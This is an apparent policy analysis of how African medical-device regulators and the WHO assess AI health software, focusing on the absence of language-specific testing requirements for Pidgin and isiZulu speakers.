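The World Health Organization can advise governments but can't regulate developers, so it doesn't impose any binding test by language. Its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) gives guidance on large multi-modal models, which include today's leading chatbots. The UN Innovation Network's summary, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*, lists the guidance's recommendations to governments, such as using laws and regulations to govern these models in medicine whatever the level of risk. AuntMinnie's news report *WHO* describes one danger the guidance covers, in which a model asked to advise a low-income country recommends treatment suited only to a rich one. *AfriMed-QA* tries to measure this problem of local content.

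In Nigeria, nobody may sell or use medical software until NAFDAC, the food and drug agency, has registered it. NAFDAC's *Guidelines for Registration of Software as a Medical Device (SaMD) in Nigeria* (2024) require evidence that the software works "in the target population in the context of clinical care". For a tool meant for Pidgin speakers, that evidence could reasonably include a test in Pidgin. But the guidelines don't mention patients' languages or artificial intelligence, so a developer could submit results in standard English and argue that they are enough. Ahanwa (2026), in *NAFDAC Regulation of AI-Powered Medical Devices in Nigeria*, criticises the rules for not requiring anyone to assess algorithms for bias, and calls for regulations specific to AI.

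Rwanda has more detailed rules. Rwanda FDA's *Guidelines for Review and Approval of Software as Medical Devices (SaMD)* (2025), in effect since December 2025, require developers to show that their test data represent the intended patients and that the software handles noisy or unexpected input. Developers must also test for bias across relevant groups. The guidelines give age, gender, ethnicity and disease severity as examples, but not language. They require consent forms for clinical trials in English, French and Kinyarwanda, even if the developer has tested the software only in English.

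One of Rwanda FDA's thresholds could also let a developer pass by testing fewer patients. Its template for assessing bias covers equalised odds, which means that a model's rates of correct detections and false alarms are the same for every group. The acceptable result is a p-value above 0.05, but a small test can produce that even when the difference is large, as happened with N-ATLaS's 30-point drop in Pidgin. A better rule would set the largest acceptable difference between groups and require a test big enough to rule out anything larger.

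In *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), South Africa's medicines regulator, SAHPRA, says it expects evidence that a device trained on foreign data works equally well on local populations. Developers should also check performance by sex, age and ethnicity where applicable. Language is again missing from the list, even though women in South Africa write to the national maternal-health service in a mixture of English and isiZulu.

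For higher-risk software, SAHPRA also requires prior approval from one of six foreign jurisdictions, such as the United States or Europe, or prequalification by the WHO. The foreign regulator is unlikely to have seen any results in isiZulu, so a South African approval could rest largely on tests in other languages unless SAHPRA uses its right to demand local evidence. SAHPRA had not yet begun to register individual medical devices when it published these requirements. For now, it licenses the companies that make or import them.

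The Star (2026) reported in April that Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board had published a guideline requiring makers of medical software to prove that their products are safe and accurate before selling them. In May, *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) described the board as still drafting rules for AI tools, with the strictest requirements for those that diagnose illness or guide treatment.

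Regulators in Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa could close the gap without new laws by requiring developers to report results by language, as they already must for other patient groups. Developers of a triage tool would then publish the number of emergencies tested and the share the tool correctly identified in each language that patients are expected to use.

Medical device rules would still miss many of the people most likely to write in Pidgin. SAHPRA, South Africa's health products regulator, doesn't consider a general-purpose language model a medical device unless someone adapts it to a medical purpose. A mother who types *e no fit drink* into an ordinary chatbot is using a product that no medical regulator has assessed in any language.
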